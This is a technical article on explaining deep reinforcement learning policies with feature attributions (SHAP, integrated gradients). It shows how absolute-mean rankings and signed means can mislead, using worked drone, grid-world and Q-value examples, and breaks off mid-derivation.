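# Global feature importance for deep reinforcement learning policies: absolute mean and signed mean attributions, and what each can hide

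## Policies, features and attribution scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a function that turns the agent's observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and a person cannot tell from its weights why a drone climbed or a car turned. Attribution methods partly explain such actions by scoring how much each observed quantity, such as a speed or a joint angle, contributed to one action in one situation.

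A local explanation accounts for a single action, and a global explanation accounts for the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) adopts these terms from earlier reviews. To get from local to global, people compute attribution scores in many situations and average them. The absolute mean ranks the observed quantities by importance. The signed mean is often read as the direction in which a quantity pushes the action. How far either reading is justified depends on what the individual scores mean, which is undefined until someone has made a few choices.

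### What a policy does

At every time step the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers called features. The observation can contain less information than the full state of the environment, but attribution researchers usually treat the two as the same and call both "states".

Actions can be discrete or continuous. A discrete action is one of a set of options, such as turning left or right, and the policy gives each option a probability. A continuous action is a number, such as the torque on a joint, and many policies compute the centre of a bell curve of fixed width and draw this number from the curve. An attribution method explains one number at a time, so Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain the probability of one option for discrete actions and the centre of the bell curve for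 continuous ones. A robot with several motors has several such numbers, and each gets its own set of scores. The benchmark tasks that Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) studied in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* range from a simulated swimmer, with 8 features and 2 action numbers, to a simulated ant, with 27 features and 8 action numbers and therefore 216 scores for each state.

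After each action, the environment gives a reward. The return is the total reward from a given state onward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Training adjusts the policy to achieve a high return. People usually average attributions that explain the action, but attributions can explain the return instead.

A running policy also produces its own data. The visited-state distribution gives the fraction of time steps that the agent spends in each state. In ordinary machine learning the data set exists before the model, but here changing the policy changes which states the agent visits and how often. For example, a drone that flies low will rarely record an obstacle overhead.

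### Splitting an action among the features

Attribution begins with a comparison. Write $f(s)$ for the policy's output in state $s$, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for its output in some reference situation that stands for "nothing known about this state". The attributions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ of the $d$ features are signed numbers that split the difference:

$$\phi_1(s) + \dots + \phi_d(s) = f(s) - f_{\text{ref}}$$

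A positive score means the feature moved the output up from the reference, and a negative score means it moved the output down. The reference can be an observation of all zeros, the average observation, or a whole sample of states, in which case $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the average output over the sample. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list all three as common practice in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

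The equation fixes only the total. To decide who gets what, the most popular method borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute in combination. The features become the players. Let $v(S)$ be the policy's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

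where the sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out feature $i$. The fraction looks forbidding but only counts orderings. Shuffle the features, reveal them one after another, and note how far the output moves at the moment when feature $i$ appears. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the Shapley value.

Shapley argued for this rule on the grounds that no other rule satisfies four conditions together. Under efficiency, the scores add up to the difference between the output with everything known and the output with nothing known. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that would change the output equally whatever else is known. Nullity gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Under linearity, if an agent follows one policy 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, each feature's score for the mixture is the same 70/30 blend of its scores for the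 two policies. Splitting the difference equally among all features, relevant or not, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity but violates nullity, so Beechey and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they remark that nullity follows from the other three.

Beechey and colleagues give a two-feature example that can be worked by hand. A self-driving car reads road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign shows "right" and "10 miles", and the car turns right with probability 1. With neither feature known, that probability is 0.5.

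Suppose the car follows the direction and ignores the distance. Knowing the direction alone then gives a probability of 1, and knowing the distance alone leaves it at 0.5. The features can be revealed in two orders. In both, the direction adds 0.5 and the distance adds nothing, so their average contributions are 0.5 and 0.

Suppose instead that a reading of 10 miles would be enough by itself to make the car turn right. Whichever feature comes first then adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. The car makes the same turn at this junction in both versions. The scores differ only because $v(\{\text{distance}\})$, the behaviour on partial information, went from 0.5 to 1.

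### Filling in the unknown features

A neural network needs a number for every input, so one cannot simply leave out the distance. SHAP, the family of methods introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), fills in missing features with values from the reference, which the SHAP documentation calls the background dataset. If the background is a single row of zeros, a missing feature is set to zero. If it holds 100 states, the software fills in the missing feature from each state in turn, runs the model each time and averages the outputs. By default, the filled-in values do not depend on the known ones (marginal filling-in), whereas conditional filling-in would use only values that occur together with the known ones. The two methods agree when the features are independent.

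The cost is a second obstacle. Exact Shapley values need $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is 256 for the swimmer and about 134 million for the ant, in every state that one wants to explain. KernelSHAP is the approximation that works for any model. Applied to a policy, in the way that Engelhardt and colleagues lay it out, it runs as follows:

1. Run the policy for some episodes, record the states, and keep a sample of them as background data.
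2. For the state to be explained, draw many random on/off patterns $z$, with one switch $z_i$ per feature.
3. For each pattern, keep the true values of the features that are on, fill in the others from the background, and record the policy's average output.
4. Fit a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d$ to these outputs by weighted least squares. The fitted coefficients are the attributions.

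The weights in step 4 are what make this more than an ordinary regression. A pattern with $k$ features on receives the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

Patterns that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. For the swimmer's 8 features, a pattern with one feature on has weight 0.125, which is twenty times the weight of a pattern with four on (0.00625). The completely empty and completely full patterns would get infinite weight, so the procedure turns them into constraints: $\phi_0$ must equal the output with nothing known, and the scores must add up to the output with all features known minus $\phi_0$. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values when it uses all patterns, and it returns an estimate when it uses a sample.

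The software's default settings can affect the scores. For the ant, the default is to re-evaluate the model about 2,100 times per state, a tiny fraction of the 134 million patterns. Since version 0.47.0, the default is also to keep only the ten features that a preliminary selection step ranks highest. At least 17 of the ant's 27 features would then score zero in any given state, however the policy uses them, and those zeros would be included in any average. Anyone explaining a policy with more than ten features should check this limit first.

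The size of the background sample is less of a concern. Engelhardt and colleagues computed scores for 1,000 states in each of six tasks with backgrounds of 1 to 100 states, and compared them with scores from a background of 1,000. With random sampling, the error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the background size. Clustering the recorded states before choosing the background gave smaller errors. Five background states were enough to bring the error below the natural spread of the scores. These results are reassuring about sampling noise, but they don't show whether recorded states are the right reference, because the large background came from the same ten episodes as the small ones.

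### Adding up gradients

Integrated gradients is the main alternative for neural networks, and it needs no on/off patterns. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A gradient taken only at the observed state can mislead. If a drone's thrust is already at its upper limit, a small change in any feature may leave it there. Every gradient is then zero, and the gradients don't show what drove the thrust to the limit.

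So the method walks to the observed state $s$ from a reference point $s'$ along a straight line and collects gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i(s) = (s_i - s'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(s' + \alpha (s - s')\bigr)}{\partial s_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, averages the results, and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from $s'$ to $s$. These scores also add up to $f(s) - f(s')$.

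If a policy outputs the product $x_1 x_2$, each feature scores ½ in the state $(1, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line from the reference to the state, both features equal $\alpha$, so the gradient for each is also $\alpha$, which averages ½. The Shapley values are the same. The product is the simplest example of an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If the reference is $(1, 0)$ instead, the scores become 0 and 1, as Sarpong and Commey point out, because only $x_2$ differs from the reference. Both sets of scores are valid because they explain the same output against different references.

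Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree under the same reference. Suppose the output is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the reference is $(0, 0)$ and the state is $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the state. The Shapley value attributes ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, called the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

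Integrated gradients is still widely used but has known weaknesses. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe how the irregular gradients of deep networks make the scores noisy. They also list variants that change the line or the reference. Expected Gradients, for example, averages over many reference points drawn from data, which makes it closer to SHAP, which uses a background sample.

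### A drone with three features

A constructed example makes the averages easy to check by hand. No one trained this policy; it is a formula chosen so that every quantity has an exact value. A hovering drone sets its thrust, counted as a change from a neutral setting so that it can be negative, by the rule

$$\text{thrust} = -2x + 0.5u - 4h$$

The height error $x$ is +1 when the drone is too high and −1 when it is too low, equally often. The payload feature $u$ is 1 when the drone carries a load and 0 when it does not, also equally often. The flag $h$ is 1 when there is an obstacle overhead, which happens in 1% of the visited states, and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent.

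Take the visited states as the reference. The average of $x$ is 0, the average of $u$ is 0.5 and the average of $h$ is 0.01, so the average thrust is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Because the rule is a plain sum, revealing a feature moves the expected thrust by the same amount whatever else is known, and every ordering gives the same contribution. Each Shapley value is then the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average, a result for linear models that Lundberg and Lee state as a corollary:

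$$\phi_x = -2x, \qquad \phi_u = 0.5\,(u - 0.5), \qquad \phi_h = -4\,(h - 0.01)$$

| State | $x$ | $u$ | $h$ | Thrust | $\phi_x$ | $\phi_u$ | $\phi_h$ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high, loaded, clear overhead | +1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | +0.25 | +0.04 | −1.71 |
| Too low, unloaded, clear overhead | −1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −0.25 | +0.04 | +1.79 |
| Too low, loaded, obstacle overhead | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | +2 | +0.25 | −3.96 | −1.71 |

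In every row, the thrust equals 0.21 plus the sum of the scores. The drone descends with a thrust of −1.5 in both the first and last rows, but for different reasons. In one case it is too high, and in the other the obstacle overrides its need to climb. The flag scores +0.04 even when there is no obstacle, because the reference contains a few states that have one.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores if the reference point is the average observation, (0, 0.5, 0.01). The drone never visits this point, which has half a payload. With an all-zero reference, the scores become $-2x$, $0.5u$ and $-4h$. An absent payload then scores 0 instead of −0.25, even though the thrust rule has not changed.

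### The two averages

Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be states recorded while the policy runs, and $\phi_i(s_n)$ the attribution of feature $i$ in state $s_n$. The absolute mean, which Engelhardt and colleagues take from a textbook by Christoph Molnar as their measure of feature importance, is

$$\text{absolute mean}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\phi_i(s_n)\bigr|$$

and the signed mean is

$$\text{signed mean}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi_i(s_n)$$

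## The absolute mean and the ranking it gives

The absolute mean drops the sign of every attribution before averaging. A feature that pushes the drone's thrust up in half of the states and down in the other half therefore gets a high score, whereas the signed mean would give it zero. People sort the features by this score and publish a bar chart of feature importance. The ranking depends on several choices made before the averaging.

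### From a running policy to a sorted list

The whole computation has eight steps:

1. Run the trained policy for several episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Draw a sample of these states to explain.
3. Choose which output of the policy to explain.
4. Choose the reference that stands in for unknown features.
5. Attribute the output to the features in every sampled state.
6. Take the absolute value of every attribution.
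7. Average these values over the states, separately for each feature.
8. Sort the features by their averages.

Engelhardt and colleagues ranked the features in their six control tasks by explaining 1,000 states drawn at random from ten episodes, with another 1,000 states as the reference. Step 5 takes nearly all the computing time, which ran to hours for the larger robots. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to reduce this time by training a second model to predict the Shapley values for any state, instead of solving a new regression in each one.

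ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial*, which accompanies a simulator of electricity markets, does not follow the first two steps. It takes its states from the replay buffer, the store of past observations that the training algorithm learns from. The first three of the tutorial's 15 training episodes follow a random policy, and the later ones follow half-trained policies with added noise, so the averages include some states that the finished policy may never visit. The choice of explained cases directly affects the global ranking, as *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) notes for clinical data.

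### What the score measures in a linear policy

Suppose the policy's output is a weighted sum, $f(s) = b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_d s_d$, and the reference is the set of visited states, in which feature $i$ averages $\mu_i$. With marginal filling-in, each Shapley value is then $w_i (s_i - \mu_i)$, as it was for the drone. Taking absolute values and averaging over the states gives

$$\text{absolute mean}_i = |w_i| \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|s_{n,i} - \mu_i\bigr|$$

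The first factor is the policy's sensitivity to the feature. The second is the feature's mean absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature varies while the policy runs. This deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations for a normally distributed feature, and $2p(1-p)$ for a 0/1 flag that is on in a fraction $p$ of the states.

For the hovering drone, the two factors are as follows:

| Feature | Size of weight | Mean absolute deviation | Absolute mean |
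|---|---|---|---|
| Height error $x$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Payload $u$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Obstacle flag $h$ | 4 | 0.0198 | about 0.08 |

The flag has the largest weight but the lowest score, because it is almost always 0. If the same drone flew through a tunnel with an obstacle overhead half the time, the flag's deviation would rise to 0.5 and its score to 2, the same as the height error's, even though the thrust rule would not change. So a low score can mean that the policy hardly responds to a feature or that the feature hardly varied during the recorded episodes, and the bar chart does not distinguish the two.

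A controller can lower a feature's score by regulating that feature well. Suppose a better drone keeps its height error within ±0.1 instead of ±1. With the same weights, the score for height error falls from 2 to 0.2, below the payload's 0.25, so the feature that the drone regulates most tightly drops to second place.

In a nonlinear policy, a feature's score also depends on how the other features vary. For example, a policy's output might be $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and equals 1 in a fraction $p$ of the states and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is then $\tfrac{1}{2} x_1 (p + x_2)$, and its absolute mean is $p$. If $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the score of $x_1$ falls with it, although $x_1$ itself varies as much as before.

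### Averaging gradients instead

A simpler way to rank features is to skip attribution and average the size of the gradient:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial f(s_n)}{\partial s_i} \right|$$

In a linear policy the gradient is the weight, so the score doesn't depend on how much the feature varies. The drone's features then score 2, 0.5 and 4, and the obstacle flag moves from last place to first. Both rankings are correct, but the gradient measures how far the thrust would move per unit of change in a feature, while the absolute mean measures how far the feature's actual departures from its average move the thrust in a typical recorded state.

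The gradient ranking also has a weakness, since it depends on the features' units. Recording the height error in centimetres instead of metres would divide its gradient by 100. The absolute mean would stay the same, because the deviation would be 100 times larger and the weight 100 times smaller. Anyone averaging gradients therefore has to put the features on a common scale first, and the choice of scale reintroduces a measure of how much each feature varies.

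In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) computed both rankings for a neural network that controls industrial air compressors. The network receives the system pressure, forecasts of air demand and the current level of each compressor, all normalised. They trained four versions, with one or three compressors and one, three or five forecast values. They averaged gradients over 800 states and computed SHAP values for 120 states against a reference set of 1,024.

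Both methods ranked pressure first in all four versions and usually ranked the first forecast value second. Their rankings differed in the version with three compressors and three forecast values, where the absolute mean ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast, while the gradients ranked the first forecast above all three compressor levels. Bezold and colleagues suggest that interactions between features made the compressor levels score higher in the larger systems. A simpler possible explanation, based on the linear formula, is that the compressor level varied more than the forecast in the sampled states. With only 120 states, the difference in ranking could also be due to chance.

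The researchers generated these states at random instead of recording them from a running system, so the generator determined how much each feature varied. A controller in operation would presumably keep the pressure near its target, so pressure could well score lower on recorded states. The published ranking describes how the network responds across a range of possible inputs, which is useful for checking plausibility, but it is not a ranking over the states a controller visits in operation.

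They also ranked the features of a network trained for only five iterations, and compressor level 1 ranked first. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned plausible control. That conclusion seems too strong, because a barely trained network may really depend on compressor level 1 more than on any other feature. The ranking would then be correct, even though the policy is bad.

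### Which number to explain when actions are discrete

When a policy has discrete actions, the output in step 3 can be at least four different quantities. The first two are the logits, which are raw scores that many networks compute for each action, and the probabilities that these networks calculate from the logits. The third is the Q-value, the return that would follow each action. Other networks, such as deep Q-networks (DQN), estimate Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The fourth is the chosen action itself, coded as a number.

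Q-values can put an irrelevant feature at the top. Suppose an agent's estimates for going left and right are

$$Q(\text{left}) = 5b + x, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 5b - x$$

where the battery level $b$ and the position $x$ are each +1 or −1, equally often and independently. For either Q-value, the battery has an absolute mean of 5 and the position has 1. Yet the agent goes left whenever $x$ is positive, whatever the battery level, because a full battery improves both prospects equally. Logits have the same problem, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Explaining the difference between the two Q-values, $2x$, gives the battery zero and the position 2.

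Probabilities avoid this, and they also reflect behaviour more closely when the policy is nearly certain. With two actions, raising the probability of one from 0.98 to 0.9999 increases the difference between their logits by 5.3, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increases it by 2.8. The first change barely affects what the agent does. A ranking based on averaged logits can therefore place a feature high because it makes a confident policy more confident.

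The chosen action works as the output to explain if there are only two actions. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) codes them as −1 and 1, so a positive score favours one action and a negative score the other. Its method, SILVER, computes attributions for states from simple control tasks, groups the states by their attributions, and fits a formula to the border between the groups. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to Atari games with more actions, and uses the original policy to label each border state with an action.

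With more than two actions, the codes become arbitrary. In one version of the lunar lander task, 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right engine. Filling in unknown features means averaging outputs, and the average of "left" and "right" is 2, the code for the main engine. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports the same problem when trained policies are replaced with linear formulas that predict the action's code. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, the formulas' return fell to essentially zero, and the paper calls such a regression ill-posed. It is safer to explain the probability of each action separately, which gives one ranking per action.

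### Policies that always do the same thing

ReShap, the successor to SILVER, also contains an accidental test of what the absolute mean measures. Qian and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms in two Atari games and the lunar lander task, and charted the absolute means. In the Atari games, the policies trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C) had become stuck on a single action. The MsPacman policy took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the RoadRunner policy took action 4 in all 278,159. All 16 features got negligible scores for both policies.

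Li and colleagues write that the attributions in each state add up to the action minus the policy's average action, so they sum to zero if the action never departs from the average. Filling in feature values from other visited states doesn't change the action either, so there are no large positive and negative scores that cancel out. Plotting software will still sort the features and stretch the bars to fill the chart, which would make it look like a ranking, so Qian and colleagues tell readers to note the scale of the axis.

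Here the near-zero scores are right, since a stuck policy ignores its inputs over the states it visits. But a feature can also score zero while affecting the average action. If the drone carried a load on every flight, $u$ would always be 1 and its score would be 0, even though the load would add 0.5 to the thrust in every state. The thrust would drop as soon as someone unloaded the drone. With the visited states as reference, the absolute mean ranks features by their share in the policy's departures from its average action, and doesn't measure how they affect that average.

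The lunar lander policies did vary their actions, and their features have physical meanings, unlike the 16 numbers that the Atari networks extract from screen images. Vertical velocity ranked first for all three algorithms. Altitude ranked second for two of them, and horizontal position ranked second for A2C, so even within one task the ranking below first place depended on how the policy was trained.

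### Several motors, one ranking

To get a single ranking for a robot with several motors, Engelhardt and colleagues divide each score by the standard deviation of the corresponding action, and then average over the $A$ action numbers:

$$FI_i = \frac{1}{A} \sum_{k=1}^{A} \frac{\text{absolute mean}_{i,k}}{\sigma(a_k)}$$

Here $\text{absolute mean}_{i,k}$ is the score of feature $i$ for action $k$, and $\sigma(a_k)$ is the standard deviation of that action over the recorded states. Dividing by $\sigma(a_k)$ puts the motors on a common scale. Otherwise, a motor with torques in the hundreds would outweigh one with torques below 1.

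Averaging across motors can give a low rank to a feature that matters to only one of them. Suppose a robot has eight motors. A sensor in its left knee has a normalised score of 0.8 for the left knee motor and 0 for the other seven, so its combined score is 0.1. A general speed reading scores 0.15 for every motor, so its combined score is also 0.15. The speed reading ranks higher, although the knee sensor largely determines what one motor does. Engelhardt and colleagues found a milder case in their simulated swimmer, where the sideways velocity of the tip had the largest effect of all features on one rotor and only a marginal effect on the other.

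Dividing by an action's standard deviation can mislead too. Suppose the drone also has a winch that it moves by $0.001u$, a thousandth of a unit when loaded. The thrust has a standard deviation of about 2.05, so its normalised scores are 0.97 for height error and 0.12 for payload. For the winch, the standard deviation and payload's absolute mean are both 0.0005, so payload's normalised score is 1. Averaged over both actions, payload gets 0.56 and height error gets 0.49, so payload ranks first because of a winch that barely moves. For an action that never varies, the formula divides zero by zero.

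Bezold and colleagues instead explain the sum of all the compressor settings. This suits a question about total air supply, but a feature that shifts work from one compressor to another scores zero if the increase and decrease are equal. Opposite effects like these occur in the ASSUME tutorial, where a power plant submits one bid for its minimum output and another for its flexible output, and a higher price forecast raises the first and lowers the second. The tutorial avoids the cancellation by drawing a separate chart for each bid. For a robot with many motors, a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each motor also keeps the effects separate, and the largest normalised score in each row would flag a feature like the knee sensor.

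### How many reference states a ranking needs

The reference-size experiment by Engelhardt and colleagues, in which about five states were enough to bring the error below the natural spread of the scores, also shows how much clustering helps. The researchers fitted the error as a power of the number of reference states $N_b$, in units of the action's standard deviation. In the two tasks with the clearest contrast, the fits were:

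| Task | Random sampling | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (8 features) | $0.38\, N_b^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\, N_b^{-0.97}$ |
| Ant (27 features) | $0.23\, N_b^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\, N_b^{-0.43}$ |

With 20 reference states, the swimmer's error is about 0.063 with sampling and 0.013 with clustering, a factor of five. For the ant, clustering roughly halves the error for any number of reference states, but the error shrinks no faster than with sampling as that number grows. Clustering took minutes at most, even for the ant.

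Results from ordinary machine learning are less favourable to clustering. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing reference data on about 50 data sets. Clustering did not consistently represent the full data better than random sampling, and it often gave larger explanation errors. Kernel thinning, which selects a small subset whose distribution stays as close as possible to that of the full data, did help. On five benchmark data sets it cut the error of SHAP and a related global measure by roughly 20 to 45%, and it generally matched random sampling with a half to a third as many samples.

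Engelhardt and colleagues used cluster centres, which are averages of states, while Baniecki and colleagues used a variant of clustering that picks actual data points. The data also differed, and recorded states from a robot with a regular gait may form tidier clusters than census or credit data. Baniecki and colleagues did not test policies, so kernel thinning looks promising for reinforcement learning but is not yet established there.

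Accurate scores can still give an unstable ranking, because a small error can swap two features whose scores are close. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew 100 reference samples of each size for a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, and compared the resulting rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical order within each quarter of the ranking, the average agreement was 0.43 with 100 reference patients and 0.64 with 1,000. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle. The set of features in each quarter changed much less than their order, so it is safer to say that a feature is among the five most important than that it ranks third.

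### Error bars for a ranking

Estimating the scores from a sample of states also adds error. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) give a test of how much of a ranking is reliable. They treat each global score as a sample average with approximately normal error. They first test whether the top-ranked feature's true score exceeds all the others, correcting for the fact that the feature was selected because its estimated score was highest. If it passes, they test the second feature against all those ranked below it, and continue down the ranking until a feature fails. The ranks that passed are all correct with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

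For $N$ independently drawn states, the standard error of a feature's absolute mean is the standard deviation of $|\phi_i|$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$. States from one episode are not independent. A drone that is too high now will probably be too high a moment later, and an episode in strong wind differs from a calm one throughout. If each episode contributes $m$ states, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the absolute scores of two states from the same episode, the sample is worth only

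$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent states. With 1,000 states from ten episodes, $m$ is 100. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 then leaves the equivalent of about 92 independent states, and the correct error bars are 3.3 times as wide as the usual formula suggests.

The simplest remedy is to treat each episode as one observation. The absolute mean is computed within each episode, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these episode averages divided by the square root of the number of episodes. To compare two features, the same calculation is applied to the difference between their scores in each episode, because both scores come from the same states and tend to rise and fall together. Separate error bars can overlap even when one feature scores higher than the other in every episode.

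If episodes differ in length, resampling is easier:

1. Draw as many episodes as the data set has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Pool their states, recompute every absolute mean and sort the features.
3. Repeat this a thousand times, and count how often each feature lands at each rank.

This only requires re-averaging the existing attributions. If a task never ends, long blocks of consecutive steps can replace episodes. Ten episodes is a small sample for either method. Attribution takes most of the compute, so explaining ten states from each of 100 episodes takes about as much compute as explaining 100 states from each of ten episodes, and it usually gives a more reliable ranking.

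Running more episodes does not remove the noise in individual attributions. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of on/off patterns, so a feature with a true score of zero can get a small positive or negative estimate. These errors tend to cancel in a signed average, but the absolute mean counts them all as positive. If the noise is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, an irrelevant feature scores about $0.8\tau$ however many states are averaged. One way to measure this noise floor is to add a dummy feature of random numbers that the policy ignores and compute its score. Real features that score no higher than the dummy cannot be meaningfully ranked against each other.

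These error bars apply only to one trained policy and one reference. Redrawing the reference a few times shows whether the choice of reference matters. A claim about what agents in general rely on in a task requires several training runs, with a separate ranking for each.

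## The signed mean and what its sign says

People usually take a positive signed mean to show that a feature raises the action, and a negative one to show that it lowers it. This reading comes from how single attributions are interpreted. In ASSUME's tutorial, a positive SHAP value means the feature contributes positively to the action, and Qian and colleagues describe a positive attribution as driving a two-action policy towards the action coded 1.

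Both statements are correct for one state, but they describe the effect of the feature's current value compared with the reference, not whether raising the feature would raise the action. When the hovering drone is too low, its height error of −1 gets an attribution of +2 because being too low increases thrust. But a higher height error means less thrust. So even the sign of a single attribution doesn't show the direction of influence, and averaging makes the problem worse.

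### The directional reading in practice

Charts of signed means seem to be rare in published analyses of policies. More often, people read a direction into other averages. Bezold and colleagues report a value of 0.374 for pressure in their one-compressor version, and say that pressure increases the controller's output by that amount compared with the reference. The number appears to come from their chart of absolute means, in which case it doesn't show direction. Their scatter plots, which are for a three-compressor version, show large positive attributions at low pressure and large negative ones at high pressure. So it would be more accurate to say that pressure moves the output by an average of 0.374, up in some states and down in others.

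*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* combines a model that predicts relapse with a reinforcement-learning policy for herbal prescriptions. It describes the prediction model's mean absolute SHAP value as "preserving the direction of effect", but taking absolute values removes the direction.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, use "mean SHAP values" to estimate which features matter for an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II, but don't say whether they took absolute values first. They presumably did, because signed means would have been close to zero for nearly every feature.

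### Averaged over visited states, every feature gets zero

Beechey and colleagues proved that, for every policy, feature and action, the feature's Shapley contribution to the action's probability averages exactly zero over the visited-state distribution (Proposition 45). The result assumes that this distribution is also the reference and that unknown features are filled in conditionally on the known ones.

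The proof is short. With conditional filling-in, $v_s(S)$ is the average output over all visited states that have the same values as $s$ for the features in $S$. Averaging $v_s(S)$ over the visited states therefore means sorting the states into groups, taking each group's average output, and weighting it by the size of the group. The result is the overall average output:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[v_s(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[f(s') \mid s'_S = s_S]\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f]$$

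The right-hand side is the same for every set $S$. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences $v_s(S \cup \{i\}) - v_s(S)$, each of which averages to $\mathbb{E}[f] - \mathbb{E}[f] = 0$.

One of Beechey and colleagues' own examples makes a good check. An agent walks clockwise around a grid of four squares and spends a quarter of its time in each. It observes the square's number and its colour. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, and the other two each have a colour of their own. The agent moves north only from square 3. The paper lists the attributions for squares 1 and 3, and the other two rows follow from the same formula. For the action "north", the probabilities and attributions are:

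| Square | Both known | Number only | Colour only | Neither | $\phi$ of number | $\phi$ of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.625 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| **Average** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All four columns of probabilities average 0.25, so the attributions must average zero. The signed mean for the square's number is therefore zero, even though that number completely determines whether the agent goes north.

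The proof in Beechey and colleagues' appendix relies on the equal averages. Their main text instead says that the result follows from efficiency, the condition that the scores in each state add up to the output minus the reference output. Efficiency is not enough, because it only makes the sum of all features' scores average zero, so one feature could average +1 and another −1. The argument also works for outputs that aren't probabilities, such as the centre of the bell curve in a continuous policy or an agent's estimate of its return. Beechey and colleagues cover the return estimate in a corollary.

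### The same result for SHAP's default

Their proof does not cover marginal filling-in, which is SHAP's default. With marginal filling-in, the average output can depend on which features are known. Suppose two features are always equal, both +1 or both −1 with equal probability, and the policy outputs their product. The average output is 1 when both features are known. It is also 1 when neither is known, because SHAP then takes both values from the same reference state. When only one is known, SHAP combines it with the other feature's value from a random reference state, and the average output is 0. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore lowers the average by 1, and the other raises it by 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value still averages zero.

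This cancellation happens for every policy. Take a state $x$ to explain and a single reference state $y$. Let $q(S)$ be the policy's output when the features in $S$ have their values from $x$ and all others have their values from $y$. The attribution of feature $i$ for this pair is

$$\phi_i(x; y) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w(|S|)\,\bigl(q(S \cup \{i\}) - q(S)\bigr), \qquad w(k) = \frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}$$

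and SHAP averages it over the reference states. Now swap the two, so that $y$ is the state to explain and $x$ is the reference:

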